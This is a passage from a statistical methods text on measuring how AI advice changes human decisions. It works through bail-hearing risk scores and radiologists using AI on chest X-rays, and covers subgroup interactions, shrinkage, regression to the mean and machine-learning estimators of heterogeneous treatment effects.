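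The table of decisions also describes the yielding cases as a group. The 8.3-point rise in bail, on the 36% of hearings where the PSA recommended it, represents about 3.0% of all hearings. The 3.4-point fall on the other 64% represents about 2.2%. More than half of the yielding cases were therefore ones where the judge would have given a signature bond alone but set bail after seeing the PSA. (The two figures add up to slightly less than 5.6 because the PSA happened to recommend bail a little more often in the unassisted arm.)

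### What a small denominator does

The estimate of −0.75 is far too imprecise to act on. Dividing the average effect by 0.056 multiplies its standard error by about 18, from 3.6 points to 64. If the judge had yielded on 30% of hearings, the standard error would have risen from 3.6 points to only 12.

The denominator is also uncertain (95% interval 1.6 to 9.7 points). With the same numerator, a rise of 9.7 points would give an effect of −0.43. A rise of 1.6 points would give −2.6, which is impossible because the effect cannot be below −1.

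The usual approximation for the standard error of a ratio combines both sources of uncertainty. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a standard error of about 0.70 and a 95% interval from −2.1 to 0.6. The possible values in that interval run from −1, where the PSA was wrong in every yielding case, to 0.6, where it was right in four out of five.

That approximation becomes unreliable when the denominator is close to zero relative to its standard error. By a common rule of thumb, the squared ratio of the denominator to its standard error should exceed 10, and here it is (5.6 / 2.0)² = 7.8. A safer method is to test each candidate value r separately and keep those for which the average effect minus r times the rise in agreement could plausibly be zero. For these data it gives a wider interval, from about −3.5 to 0.6, though the upper end hardly changes.

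Dividing the sample makes the problem worse. Among non-white defendants, agreement rose by 3.0 points, with an interval from −3.1 to 9.0. Because the true rise could be zero, no finite interval can be guaranteed to contain the effect among yielding cases in that group.

When agreement barely changes, it is better to report the average effect and the rise in agreement side by side. The average is also the relevant figure for deciding whether to provide the PSA. The effect among yielding cases is more useful to someone redesigning the advice, because the advice changes only those decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess tested several designs in an online experiment where participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best design was based on the assumption that people follow a recommendation only when they are unsure. Participants who used it did better than people without assistance and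 better than the best algorithm alone.

### What contrarian cases do to the formula

If some cases are contrarian, the rise in agreement is no longer the share that yields. With c for the contrarian share and τ_c for the effect among contrarian cases,

rise in agreement = y − c

average effect = y × τ_y + c × τ_c.

Dividing the second by the first gives

τ_y + c × (τ_y + τ_c) / (y − c).

The second term is the bias. Suppose the judge yields in 10% of cases and 4.4% are contrarian, which also produces a rise of 5.6 points. The PSA is right in half of the yielding cases, so the true effect there is zero. It is right in 80% of the contrarian cases, where the judge abandons a decision that matched the PSA, so the effect there is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The average effect is 4.4 × (−0.6) = −2.6 points, and the formula gives −2.6 / 5.6 = −0.47. A researcher would conclude that yielding did serious harm,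 although all the harm came from the contrarian cases.

The bias disappears if the PSA is equally accurate on both types, since τ_c is then exactly −τ_y. It can also be large enough to detect from the estimate alone. If the PSA were right in 90% of the yielding cases and 10% of the contrarian ones, the formula would give an effect of about 2, twice the maximum possible.

Contrarian cases could easily arise in this trial because the printout contained the scores and a summary of the person's criminal history as well as the recommendation. A judge who intended to set bail might expect a risk score of 6, see a 4, and decide on a signature bond, even though the PSA recommended bail.

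If agreement falls in any group of cases, some of those cases must be contrarian. In Dane County, estimated agreement rose for both kinds of recommendation, for men and women, and for white and non-white defendants. This is mildly reassuring, but each group could still contain contrarian cases that are outnumbered by yielding ones. By the same reasoning as the earlier bounds on harm, the two agreement rates alone imply that contrarian cases could make up as much as 24.5% of hearings, in which case yielding cases would make up 30.1%.

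A person's type can also change with experience of the AI, and Wang and Baiocchi define similar classes that allow for this.

### Grouping defendants by how they would behave

The earlier analysis of the same trial by Imai and colleagues classifies defendants, rather than the judge's responses, by what each defendant would do if released and if detained.

| Group | If released | If detained |
|---|---|---|
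| Safe | No crime | No crime |
| Preventable | Crime | No crime |
| Risky | Crime | Crime |

Statisticians call such groups principal strata. A useful recommendation would lead the judge to detain fewer safe people and more preventable ones. It is less clear how it should change decisions about risky people, because detention does not stop them from offending. The method of Ben-Michael and colleagues cannot separate risky people from preventable ones, because it uses only behaviour on a signature bond. It therefore counts bail for a risky person as a correct decision, even though bail would not stop that person from offending.

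The finer classification requires more assumptions. The table has no row for people who would commit a crime only if detained, because Imai and colleagues assume there are none. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, someone who has spent their savings on bail turns to theft.

Even with that assumption, the trial identifies only the direction of each effect and a range for its size. In the example of 100 hearings per arm, the judge gave signature bonds to 57 safe people without the PSA and 54 with it. The share of safe people given bail therefore rose by 3 / g, where g is the number of safe people in each arm. Since g lies between 57 and 80, the increase is between 3.8 and 5.3 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the same difference in signature bonds to measure unnecessary bail, but they don't need to divide it by g.

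To estimate the size, Imai and colleagues add the much stronger assumption that, among people with the same recorded features and the same access to the PSA, the judge's decision is unrelated to how those people would behave. Suppose that, among similar defendants, 30% of those released commit a crime and 20% of those detained do. Under the assumption, each rate applies to the whole group, so 20% are risky, 10% are preventable and 70% are safe. The researchers then compare the judge's decisions between the arms, weighting each case by its estimated chance of belonging to the stratum.

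The judge knew things that the records do not contain, such as whether a person had a job. If the judge released people with jobs, and these people were less likely to offend, then more than 30% of the detained would have committed a crime on release. Using 30% as the estimate would then put too many people in the safe group and too few in the preventable one.

Imai and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming a correlation of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3 between the unexplained parts of the judge's decision and the person's risk, to see how much this might matter. The results were largely the same, although those for women became much less certain. The true correlation cannot be determined from the trial.

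The main analysis separated small from large bail amounts, which split preventable cases into two groups. For missed court dates, it classified about 67% of cases as safe, 13% as preventable by some amount of bail and 20% as risky. The PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions in any group.

The PSA's effect may have differed by gender. The judge seemed to become more lenient toward women, whatever their risk. For violent crime, the judge seemed to become stricter with men in the preventable and risky groups, while decisions about safe men hardly changed. If so, the PSA improved decisions about men but did not help the judge distinguish risky women from safe ones. Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The sample contained only 400 women, few of whom committed a violent crime. The later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which needs neither of the extra assumptions,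 found no significant change in the judge's error rate for women or for men.

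## Estimating effects for groups and people named in advance

The PSA seemed to make the Dane County judge more lenient toward women and stricter with some men. To show that advice affects two groups differently, a researcher must estimate the difference between the two effects and the uncertainty in that difference. This is simplest when the researcher names the groups before seeing the results.

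### The interaction model

In the hospital example with two machines, advice raised accuracy on routine scans from 82% to 87%, and lowered it on scans from the older machine from 72% to 62%. Let T equal 1 if the radiologist saw the advice and 0 otherwise, and let S equal 1 if the scan came from the older machine. The researcher regresses correctness on both and on their product:

C = β₀ + β₁T + β₂S + β₃(T × S) + error.

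| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Unassisted accuracy on routine scans | 82% |
| β₁ | Effect of the advice on routine scans | +5 points |
| β₂ | How much lower or higher unassisted accuracy is on the older machine's scans | −10 points |
| β₃ | Effect on the older machine's scans, minus the effect on routine scans | −15 points |

The coefficient on the product, β₃, is called the interaction. It is the difference between the two effects, so the effect on the older machine's scans is β₁ + β₃ = −10 points. If S is a number, such as a radiologist's years of experience, β₃ is the change in the effect with each extra year, assuming the change is steady.

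Random assignment of the advice makes both effects causal, but it doesn't make β₃ the effect of the machine. The older machine may be in the emergency department, where patients are sicker, and replacing it would not change how sick they are.

The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose advice cuts the error rate from 20% to 10% in one group and from 4% to 2% in another. It halves errors in both, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale, but it prevents ten errors per 100 cases in the first group and two in the second. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, describe a trial of ultrasound for infants with suspected hip problems in which the risk ratios were similar across subgroups (p = 0.14) while the risk differences varied strongly (p < 0.001). The difference in percentage points is usually more useful for deciding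 where to show advice, because it gives the number of errors prevented per 100 cases.

### Why "significant in one group only" does not show a difference

Many researchers test each group separately instead of testing the interaction. If the effect is significant among experienced radiologists but not among new ones, they conclude that experience matters. The blog post *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* shows the mistake with two estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the larger one is significant. But their difference is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so chance could easily explain it.

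Group size alone can produce the same pattern. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) describes a hypothetical trial in which a drug reduces deaths by 29% among 260 younger patients and by 27% among 500 older ones. Only the result for older patients is significant, although their estimated benefit is slightly smaller. The interaction test gives p = 0.89.

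The mistake is easy to make even when the groups are the same size. Suppose an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is identical for men and women. Each half of the sample then has only about a 50% chance of detecting it. As *p value variability and subgroup testing* points out, half of such experiments will find a significant effect in exactly one group.

In Martin's separate results for the chest X-ray designs, for example, the link between well-matched confidence and a larger gain was significant in the second-look design but not in the washout design. However, the two estimates differ by 0.66 points with a standard error of about 0.35, so the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero.

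The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that researchers who test for an interaction (a difference in effect between groups) report the estimated difference with its confidence interval and state which groups they named in advance. The interval shows how large a difference the data still allow, which matters because a large p-value does not show that the effects are equal. In one survey the guideline cites, 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those used an interaction test.

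### Repeated decisions by the same person on the same case

The standard error of an interaction is also easy to get wrong. Suppose 20 radiologists each read the same 50 scans, with advice on a random half, for a total of 1,000 readings. If accuracy is about 80% both with and without advice, a formula that treats the readings as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average effect.

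The formula doesn't account for advice helping some radiologists more than others. If the true effect varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 8 points, a sample of 20 leaves a standard error of at least 8 / √20 = 1.8 points, however many scans they each read. The effect also varies between scans. If its standard deviation there is 20 points, using 50 scans leaves a standard error of at least 20 / √50 = 2.8 points, regardless of the number of radiologists. This uncertainty from the scans alone is larger than the total uncertainty the formula gives.

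A crossed random-effects model estimates both kinds of variation. "Crossed" means that each radiologist reads many scans and each scan has many readers. For radiologist r and scan i, the model is

C = β₀ + β₁T + β₂S + β₃(T × S) + (aᵣ + bᵣT) + (cᵢ + dᵢT) + error.

Here aᵣ is how much more accurate than average radiologist r is without advice, and bᵣ is how much more than average they gain from advice. The terms cᵢ and dᵢ are the corresponding differences for scan i. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) is the usual reference for such models, and its abstract warns of substantial biases when researchers account for variation among only the people or only the items they judge.

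Some researchers include aᵣ and cᵢ but leave out bᵣ and dᵢ. This allows for differences in skill and difficulty but assumes that everyone gains equally. In simulations in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, ignoring variation in the effect between groups of related observations raised the false positive rate to about 20–50%. Modelling differences in baseline level did not fix this.

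The main alternative is an ordinary regression with two-way clustered standard errors. The method estimates three variances and combines them:

variance = (clustered by person) + (clustered by case) − (clustered by person and case together).

The subtraction prevents double counting, because two readings of one scan by one radiologist share both the scan and the radiologist. This method requires no assumption about how the effects are distributed. However, *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) shows that the standard two-way formula can understate the variance, whereas clustering on a single dimension is conservative when only that dimension matters. The paper recommends two-way clustering when the researcher has sampled, or assigned the treatment, along both dimensions. An experiment whose results are meant to apply to other radiologists and other scans meets this condition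 because it has sampled both.

Researchers can also use one method to check the other. *(De)Noise* (2024), an experiment in which people assessed apartments, fitted crossed random effects for participants and apartments and compared the models with two-way clustered regressions. Both participants and apartments varied significantly in all six models.

Whether variation among radiologists or among scans matters more depends on which of them the strata divide. Precision is limited by the number of radiologists in each group when a researcher compares experienced with new radiologists, and by the number of scans from each machine when the comparison is between two machines. Martin compared radiologists, and clustering by patient as well as by radiologist changed the standard error for accuracy only from 0.247 to 0.246.

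Published studies often omit the information needed for these corrections. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of AI help in finding lung nodules, included only studies in which the same radiologists read the same scans with and without AI. None of those studies reported how strongly each radiologist's readings were correlated, so the pooled intervals are probably too narrow.

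### Shrinkage

An organisation may want an estimate for each person as well as for groups. Each person contributes few decisions, so the highest and lowest estimates tend to be partly due to luck. Shrinkage pulls each estimate toward the overall mean, and pulls the noisy ones most. The usual method is called empirical Bayes because it estimates from the data how much people really differ. *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics* (Walters, 2024) sets it out in three steps.

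Suppose a study estimates the effect of advice on three radiologists' accuracy.

| Radiologist | Estimated effect | Standard error | Weight on own estimate | Shrunken effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | 7 | 0.42 | +4.0 |
| B | +5 | 2 | 0.90 | +4.6 |
| C | −10 | 5 | 0.59 | −5.5 |

The first two columns of numbers are the result of step one, which estimates each effect and its standard error.

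The second step is to estimate how much the true effects vary. The mean estimate is +1, so the estimates differ from it by 7, 4 and −11, and their variance is (49 + 16 + 121) / 3 = 62. The part due to noise is the average squared standard error, (49 + 4 + 25) / 3 = 26. That leaves 62 − 26 = 36 for real differences, or a standard deviation of 6 points. If the subtraction gave zero or less, there would be no evidence of differences beyond noise, and every estimate would shrink all the way to the mean.

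Step three combines each person's estimate with the mean:

shrunken effect = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × mean, where w = 36 / (36 + standard error²).

For radiologist A, w = 36 / (36 + 49) = 0.42, so the shrunken effect is 0.42 × 8 + 0.58 × 1 = 4.0. Radiologist B's original estimate was lower but much more precise, and B now ranks above A.

Three people are too few to estimate the variance reliably, and studies use dozens or more. The formula comes from assuming that the true effects follow a normal distribution. But Walters notes that, by the James–Stein theorem, this kind of shrinkage lowers the total squared error across the group even when that assumption is wrong. It can still make the estimate worse for an individual. If A really gains 8 points, the shrunken estimate is only half the true gain.

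Shrinkage also changes how much the effects appear to vary. Raw estimates vary more than the true effects because they include noise, while shrunken estimates vary less. With a weight of 0.5 for everyone, the standard deviation of the shrunken estimates is about 70% of that of the true effects.

### How much the effect varied between radiologists

Yu and colleagues applied this method to their 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment, measuring benefit as the reduction in probability error, in points out of 100. After shrinkage, the effects ranged from −1.3 points for the radiologist harmed most to +1.4 for the one helped most. Effects for the middle half of the radiologists spanned 0.8 points. Unassisted errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the effects were modest but large enough to change how radiologists ranked. The range was much wider, from −8.9 to +5.6, for judging whether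 the X-ray was abnormal at all.

Yu and colleagues then looked for features that would predict who benefits. As a benchmark, they split 136 radiologists at the median effect. The upper half gained 0.47 points and the lower half lost 0.36, a gap of 0.83. Two halves sorted by their effects will always differ, so the very small p-value for this gap is not evidence that radiologists differ. The gap is useful only as an upper limit on what a yes-or-no predictor could achieve.

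Researchers tested three predictors of how much a radiologist would benefit from AI assistance: more than six years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, and previous use of AI tools. They fitted a model combining all three to data from half of the radiologists, used it to predict which of the others would benefit more, and then swapped the halves. The radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points, while those predicted to benefit less gained 0.09. None of the three features predicted overall benefit on its own either.

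A hospital has no basis in these data for giving the AI only to its junior staff. But experience could still be a predictor about half as good as the benchmark, because the 95% interval for the difference between the two groups is roughly −0.5 to +0.4 if we treat their published intervals as independent.

Pranav Rajpurkar, a senior author of the study, said in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* that "we need to personalize assistive AI systems." That is difficult without reliable predictors. Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response to AI directly, on test cases that resemble the hospital's own patients.

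### Regression to the mean

Unassisted skill seems a more promising predictor of who benefits from AI than experience, since people who make more errors have more to gain. But testing this with the same readings used to measure the benefit creates a false result. Suppose two radiologists each have a true error of 10 points, with or without AI, so neither benefits.

| | Measured error without AI | Measured error with AI | Apparent benefit |
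|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky without AI | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| Lucky without AI | 8 | 10 | −2 |

By chance, one of the two radiologists gets several hard X-rays in the unassisted condition and looks worse than they are. Their luck in the AI condition is independent of this and neutral on average, so their error returns to 10 and the AI appears to have helped. The opposite happens to the other radiologist. A researcher who plots benefit against unassisted error finds a perfect line with a slope of 1 and wrongly concludes that the AI helps weak radiologists and harms strong ones.

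The cause is that unassisted error appears on both sides of the comparison, once as the measure of skill and once inside the benefit (unassisted error minus assisted error). Any bad luck raises both. If β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in measured error that reflects real skill, then

slope from the same readings = λβ + (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.8, a true slope of zero appears as 0.2, and a true slope of 0.2 appears as 0.36.

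Sample splitting removes the second term by using different cases for the two measurements. Yu and colleagues left out one X-ray at a time. They measured a radiologist's skill on all the other unassisted X-rays and used the one left out to calculate the benefit, so luck on one X-ray could not affect both measurements. The slope then becomes λβ, which is still too flat because the skill measure is noisy. Dividing the slope by an estimate of λ corrects for this.

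When Yu and colleagues used the same readings to measure both unassisted error and benefit, each extra point of error went with 0.357 points more benefit, a highly significant result. The slope was 0.309 before they divided by λ, which enlarges the false part of the slope and cannot remove it. When they used separate X-rays for the two measurements, the slope was still positive but no longer significant.

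The method assumes that luck on one X-ray is independent of luck on the next. A radiologist who was tired throughout an unassisted session would look weak on every X-ray in it. Leaving one X-ray out would not help, but measuring skill in a separate session would.

### Accuracy and calibration together

Martin asked whether skill and calibration together predict better than skill alone. Calibration here means how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy, so a radiologist who is 90% accurate and 94% confident on average has a gap of 4 points. Martin used yes-or-no accuracy for all 227 radiologists, and measured skill and calibration on cases other than the one used for the outcome.

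| Change in a radiologist's trait | Change in the gain from AI when the model includes only that trait | Change when it includes both |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy higher by one standard deviation | −0.339 points (p = 0.052) | −0.685 points (p = 0.005) |
| Calibration better by one standard deviation | −0.009 points (p = 0.96) | +0.493 points (p = 0.026) |

These associations are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points. Calibration alone does not predict the gain because accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated (the coefficients in the table imply a correlation of about 0.7). Their accuracy leaves them less room to improve, but better calibration is associated with larger gains, so the two roughly cancel.

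That correlation limits how useful the finding would be to a hospital. By Martin's model, a radiologist one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above in calibration would gain about 1.7 points, while a radiologist with the opposite profile would lose about 0.7. But if the two traits are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, they are that far apart, in either direction, in fewer than one radiologist in a hundred. A radiologist one standard deviation below average on both would gain 0.7 points, barely more than the average radiologist.

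The results also depend on some of Martin's choices. When Martin measured calibration by comparing stated probabilities with how often findings were present, the coefficient fell to 0.36 and was not significant. In the smaller list of 140 radiologists, the coefficients were −0.43 for accuracy and +0.34 for calibration, neither significant. Both intervals include the full-sample estimates, so the smaller sample does not contradict the larger one. The analysis reused existing data, and Martin did not preregister it.

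### The experiment behind Martin's analysis

Martin was testing whether a result from ordinary people extends to experts. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 online participants to judge the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. They randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half the photographs, and the other 239 never saw it. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

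The design avoids regression to the mean because the researchers measured each participant's accuracy and calibration on 80 photographs that nobody saw with AI, and measured the outcome on the other 80. It also has a control group, so the interaction model applies directly:

accuracy = α₀ + α₁A + α₂K + β₀T + β₁(A × T) + β₂(K × T) + error,

where A is a person's accuracy on the first set of photographs, K is their calibration and T shows whether they had AI on the second set. The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points on average. The gain was 2.2 points smaller for each standard deviation of accuracy and 1.4 points larger for each standard deviation of calibration, both significant. The model predicts a gain of nearly 10 points for people with low accuracy and good calibration, and under 3 for those with high accuracy and poor calibration.

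When the AI was right, more confident people gained less from it, by 2.5 points per standard deviation of confidence, presumably because they overruled it. When it was wrong, they seemed to be harmed less, by 1.9 points, but the standard error was 1.3, so this could be chance.

Noise in the skill measure could also explain the calibration result. Nearly 80% of participants were overconfident, so among people with the same measured accuracy, the better calibrated were mostly the less confident. If confidence partly reflects true skill, those people were probably less skilled than their measured accuracy suggested. They would then gain more from the AI because of their lower skill, and researchers would mistake this for an effect of calibration. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, warn that this kind of noise can lead researchers to report known effects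 as new ones.

Caplin and colleagues checked for this by repeatedly dividing the first 80 photographs into two sets and using the skill measured on one to correct for noise in the other. In their online appendix, the correction raises the estimate for calibration from 1.35 to 1.84 points (standard error 0.84), so noise does not seem to explain their result. Martin's analysis of the radiologists has no equivalent correction, so noise could still explain the result there.

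### What would settle the difference

Martin disagrees with Yu and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that weaker radiologists tended to gain more, but neither found a statistically significant association when skill was the only predictor. They differed in how they measured performance, which radiologists they included, and whether they accounted for calibration.

A new experiment could test these explanations separately. Researchers would recruit radiologists who were not in the original data and measure their accuracy and calibration in an unassisted session. They would randomly assign the AI in a later session with different X-rays. Two sets of baseline X-rays would let them correct for noise as Caplin and colleagues did. The researchers would specify the model in advance and report its results for both accuracy and probability error. If calibration predicted larger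 gains in accuracy but not larger reductions in probability error, the choice of measure would be the likely reason for the disagreement.

Even a clear result would not show that improving people's calibration makes AI more useful to them. Caplin and colleagues calculated that, among participants who work with AI, perfect calibration would narrow the gap between the stronger and the weaker from 3.9 points to 2.3. Their calculation assumes that training would produce the gains that the regression associates with calibration. But well-calibrated people may also be more careful or more attentive, and training might not change those traits.

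*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes an experiment that tried to change people's calibration. When participants who did a calibration exercise disagreed with the AI, they more often followed whichever of the two was more confident. Their final accuracy was higher than the AI's 75%, while participants without the exercise did no better than the AI. But those who did the exercise also gave better initial answers, which were 78% accurate before they saw any advice, so their higher final accuracy may have little to do with better use of the AI.

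To separate the two, researchers could randomly assign both the calibration exercise and the AI, which gives four groups. They could estimate the exercise's effect on unaided accuracy by comparing the two groups without the AI. They could use the interaction between the exercise and the AI to estimate how much the exercise changes the benefit of the advice.

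## Searching for unknown groups with machine learning

To use the interaction model, an analyst must name the groups in advance. Martin tested two traits of radiologists, so a regression with two interactions was enough. A hospital's log may hold dozens of features for each decision, such as the machine, the body part, the AI's confidence and the reader's caseload, and the AI's advice may do harm only under certain combinations of them. Thirty yes-or-no features define more than a billion combinations, far too many to test one by one. Machine-learning methods instead estimate the conditional effect τ(x) from all the features at once.

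### When a search is worthwhile

Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) report in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* that 76 of 189 randomised trials in leading economics journals gave effects for at least one subgroup. Researchers who choose groups after seeing the results risk reporting noise. Naming the groups in advance prevents this, but leaves out whatever the other features could reveal. A machine-learning search makes sense when there are many features, plentiful data and no strong guess about which features matter.

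When there is good reason to expect an effect to vary with a particular feature, that feature should be tested separately before a broader search. In *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, Athey and Wager (2019) analysed synthetic data on 10,391 students in 76 schools, modelled on an experiment that taught US high school students that intelligence can grow. A machine-learning search found no significant variation in the effect. A simple comparison of the effect between schools by students' average mindset before the lessons, one of two features named beforehand, gave p = 0.003.

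In their 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI assistance when the AI explained its output and when the person and the AI divided the task, and that crowdworkers gained less than other participants. These features, along with the relative strength of the person and the AI, are guesses about what determines where assistance helps. The findings come from comparing different experiments, but a researcher can test the same features directly by varying or recording them within one experiment.

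### Separate models for each arm

The obvious way to search is to train one model on the assisted decisions and another on the unassisted ones. Each model predicts accuracy from the features, and the estimated effect is the difference:

τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x).

Statisticians call recipes like this, which work with any prediction algorithm, metalearners. This one is the T-learner, because it uses two models.

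The weakness of fitting a separate model to each arm is that each is fitted to predict accuracy, and the difference between two good predictions can be a poor estimate of the effect of advice. Suppose advice has no effect. Four-fifths of scans are clear and people read 90% of them correctly, while the rest are blurred and people read 60% correctly. The model for the unassisted arm captures this pattern. The model for the assisted arm, fitted to different data, misses it and predicts the average of 84% for every scan. Subtracting the first prediction from the second wrongly implies that advice lowers accuracy by 6 points on clear scans and raises it by 24 on blurred ones.

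Most algorithms make such mistakes more likely because they simplify their models, for example by setting weak patterns to zero. In *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Nie and Wager (2017) point out that simplifying each arm's model separately can push the estimated effect away from zero even when the true effect is zero everywhere.

*Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) shows this with simulated data. The outcome varied jaggedly with one feature, the treatment had no effect, and 10% of units received it on one side of the feature's range but 90% on the other. The model fitted to each arm was therefore least reliable where that arm had few units, and the difference between the two models was large and erratic. Two methods that estimate the effect directly cut the squared bias by factors of roughly 10 and 100. The problem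 is milder in an evenly split trial, but the two models still fit different noise.

### The doubly robust pseudo-outcome

Estimating the effect directly would be easy if each case came with its own value of C(1) − C(0). No case does, but a researcher can calculate a substitute that is correct on average. If π is the probability that a case receives advice and T is 1 when it does, the substitute is

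φ = (T − π) / [π(1 − π)] × [C − μ̂_T(x)] + μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x),

where μ̂_T is the model for the arm the case was in. The last two terms are the T-learner's estimate. The rest corrects it, using the gap between what happened and what the model predicted.

In an evenly split trial, π is 0.5 and the multiplier is +2 for assisted cases and −2 for unassisted ones. Suppose the models predict 80% accuracy with advice and 70% without it for a certain kind of scan. The pseudo-outcomes are then

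| | Decision correct | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Advice hidden | −0.5 | +1.5 |

None of these numbers resembles the effect on any single scan. But if the models are right, the assisted cases average 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.1, which is the true 10-point gain, and the unassisted cases average the same.

The average pseudo-outcome stays correct even when the models make errors. Suppose the model for the assisted arm predicts 90% when the truth is 80%. The pseudo-outcomes then average 0 among assisted cases and 0.2 among unassisted ones, so the average across both arms is still 0.1. The T-learner's estimate would have been 0.2.

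Kennedy's procedure, the DR-learner, trains the models on one part of the data, then calculates φ on another part and regresses it on the features there. The researcher then swaps the two parts' roles and averages the results, which is called cross-fitting. The method is called "doubly robust" because, as *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) states, the estimate is unbiased if either the assignment probabilities or the outcome models are correct. In a randomised trial the researcher sets the probabilities, so the first condition always holds.

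### The R-learner

Nie and Wager start from a different equation. Let m(x) be the accuracy on cases with features x, averaged over both arms. Then

C − m(x) = (T − π) × τ(x) + error.

If advice adds 10 points and half of the cases receive it, assisted accuracy is 5 points above m(x) and unassisted accuracy is 5 points below. The R-learner first fits m̂(x), predicting each case from data that exclude it. It then chooses the function τ that minimises

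Σ [(C − m̂(x)) − (T − π) × τ(x)]² + a penalty for complexity.

The R-learner applies the penalty to the effect itself, so it reports differences between cases only when the data support them. This can help when the effect of advice is simple, even if accuracy depends on the features in a very complicated way.

The same minimisation is a weighted regression of (C − m̂(x)) / (T − π) on the features, with weights (T − π)², as *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) sets out. In an evenly split trial, all the weights are equal, and the regression's outcome is 2(C − m̂(x)) for assisted decisions and −2(C − m̂(x)) for unassisted ones. If m̂ is the midpoint of the two arms' models, these outcomes are the doubly robust pseudo-outcomes. With m̂ = 75% in the example above, a correct assisted decision again gets 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5. The choice between the DR-learner and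 the R-learner therefore matters much less in such a trial than in observational data.

*Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) introduced another method, the X-learner, which uses each arm's model to fill in the missing outcomes of the other arm. In the paper's simulations, the X-learner did well, but no metalearner was best throughout.

### The causal forest

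A causal forest is built from decision trees. Each split in a tree is chosen to make the effect of AI assistance differ as much as possible between the two resulting groups. A tree might first split decisions by whether the AI's confidence exceeds 90%, then split the lower-confidence cases by machine. The final groups are called the tree's leaves.

A tree that searches thousands of splits will find some where the effect looks large by chance. The remedy is honesty, a form of sample splitting within each tree. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) defines a tree as honest if it uses each case's outcome either to place the splits or to estimate the effect within a leaf, but not both.

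The forest grows many trees on random subsamples. To estimate the effect for features x, it gives each case i a weight αᵢ(x) that reflects how often the case shares a leaf with x, and calculates

τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x)(Cᵢ − m̂(xᵢ))(Tᵢ − π) / Σ αᵢ(x)(Tᵢ − π)².

With an even split, this reduces to a weighted mean of the same pseudo-outcomes, where the forest determines which cases count as similar.

### What randomisation simplifies

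With observational data, a researcher must also model who received the advice, and an error in that model can produce an apparent effect where none exists. In a trial, the researcher knows the true probability of receiving it and can use that in the formulas. Errors in m̂(x) then reduce precision but do not bias the pseudo-outcomes.

The analyst must still use the right probability of treatment for each case. Nie and Wager use data from an experiment on telephone calls urging people to vote, in which some groups were more likely to be called than others. An analysis that ignored this difference estimated the effect on turnout at 4 percentage points. A correct analysis showed with high confidence that the effect was less than 1 point in either direction. An analyst would make the same error in a trial that showed AI advice on 70% of emergency scans and 50% of other scans if they used a single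 probability for all scans.

### Why a fitted effect is only a ranking score

All these methods return a number for every case, such as "+13 points for this scan". There are several reasons to treat this number as a score for sorting cases rather than as a measurement.

The main difficulty is the number of features. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite a classic result that, in the worst case, no method can learn a smooth function (one with two bounded derivatives) from N observations and d features with an error that shrinks faster than N to the power −2/(4 + d). At that rate, halving the error takes about six times as much data with one feature and about 4,100 times as much with 20. Methods do better when only a few features matter, but researchers cannot confirm this from the data.

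Large trials give reason for caution too. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, applied 17 methods, including metalearners and causal forests, to two trials of aspirin after stroke with about 20,000 patients each. They trained each method on two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. In the training data, patients whom a model predicted aspirin would harm did fare worse with it. For all 17 methods, that pattern disappeared in the test data, and also when they trained on one trial and tested on the other. Aspirin may have much the same effect on most of these patients, in which case there was little to find, but every method still produced a spread of individual effects.

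Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore treat the model's output as a proxy for τ(x), not as an estimate of it for each case. They freeze the proxy and use fresh data to test whether it is related to the true effects, which gives valid answers however bad the model is.

### Three checks on fresh data

Let s be the predicted benefit for a case and s̄ its mean. On data that played no part in training, the researcher fits

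C = controls + β₁(T − π) + β₂(T − π)(s − s̄) + error.

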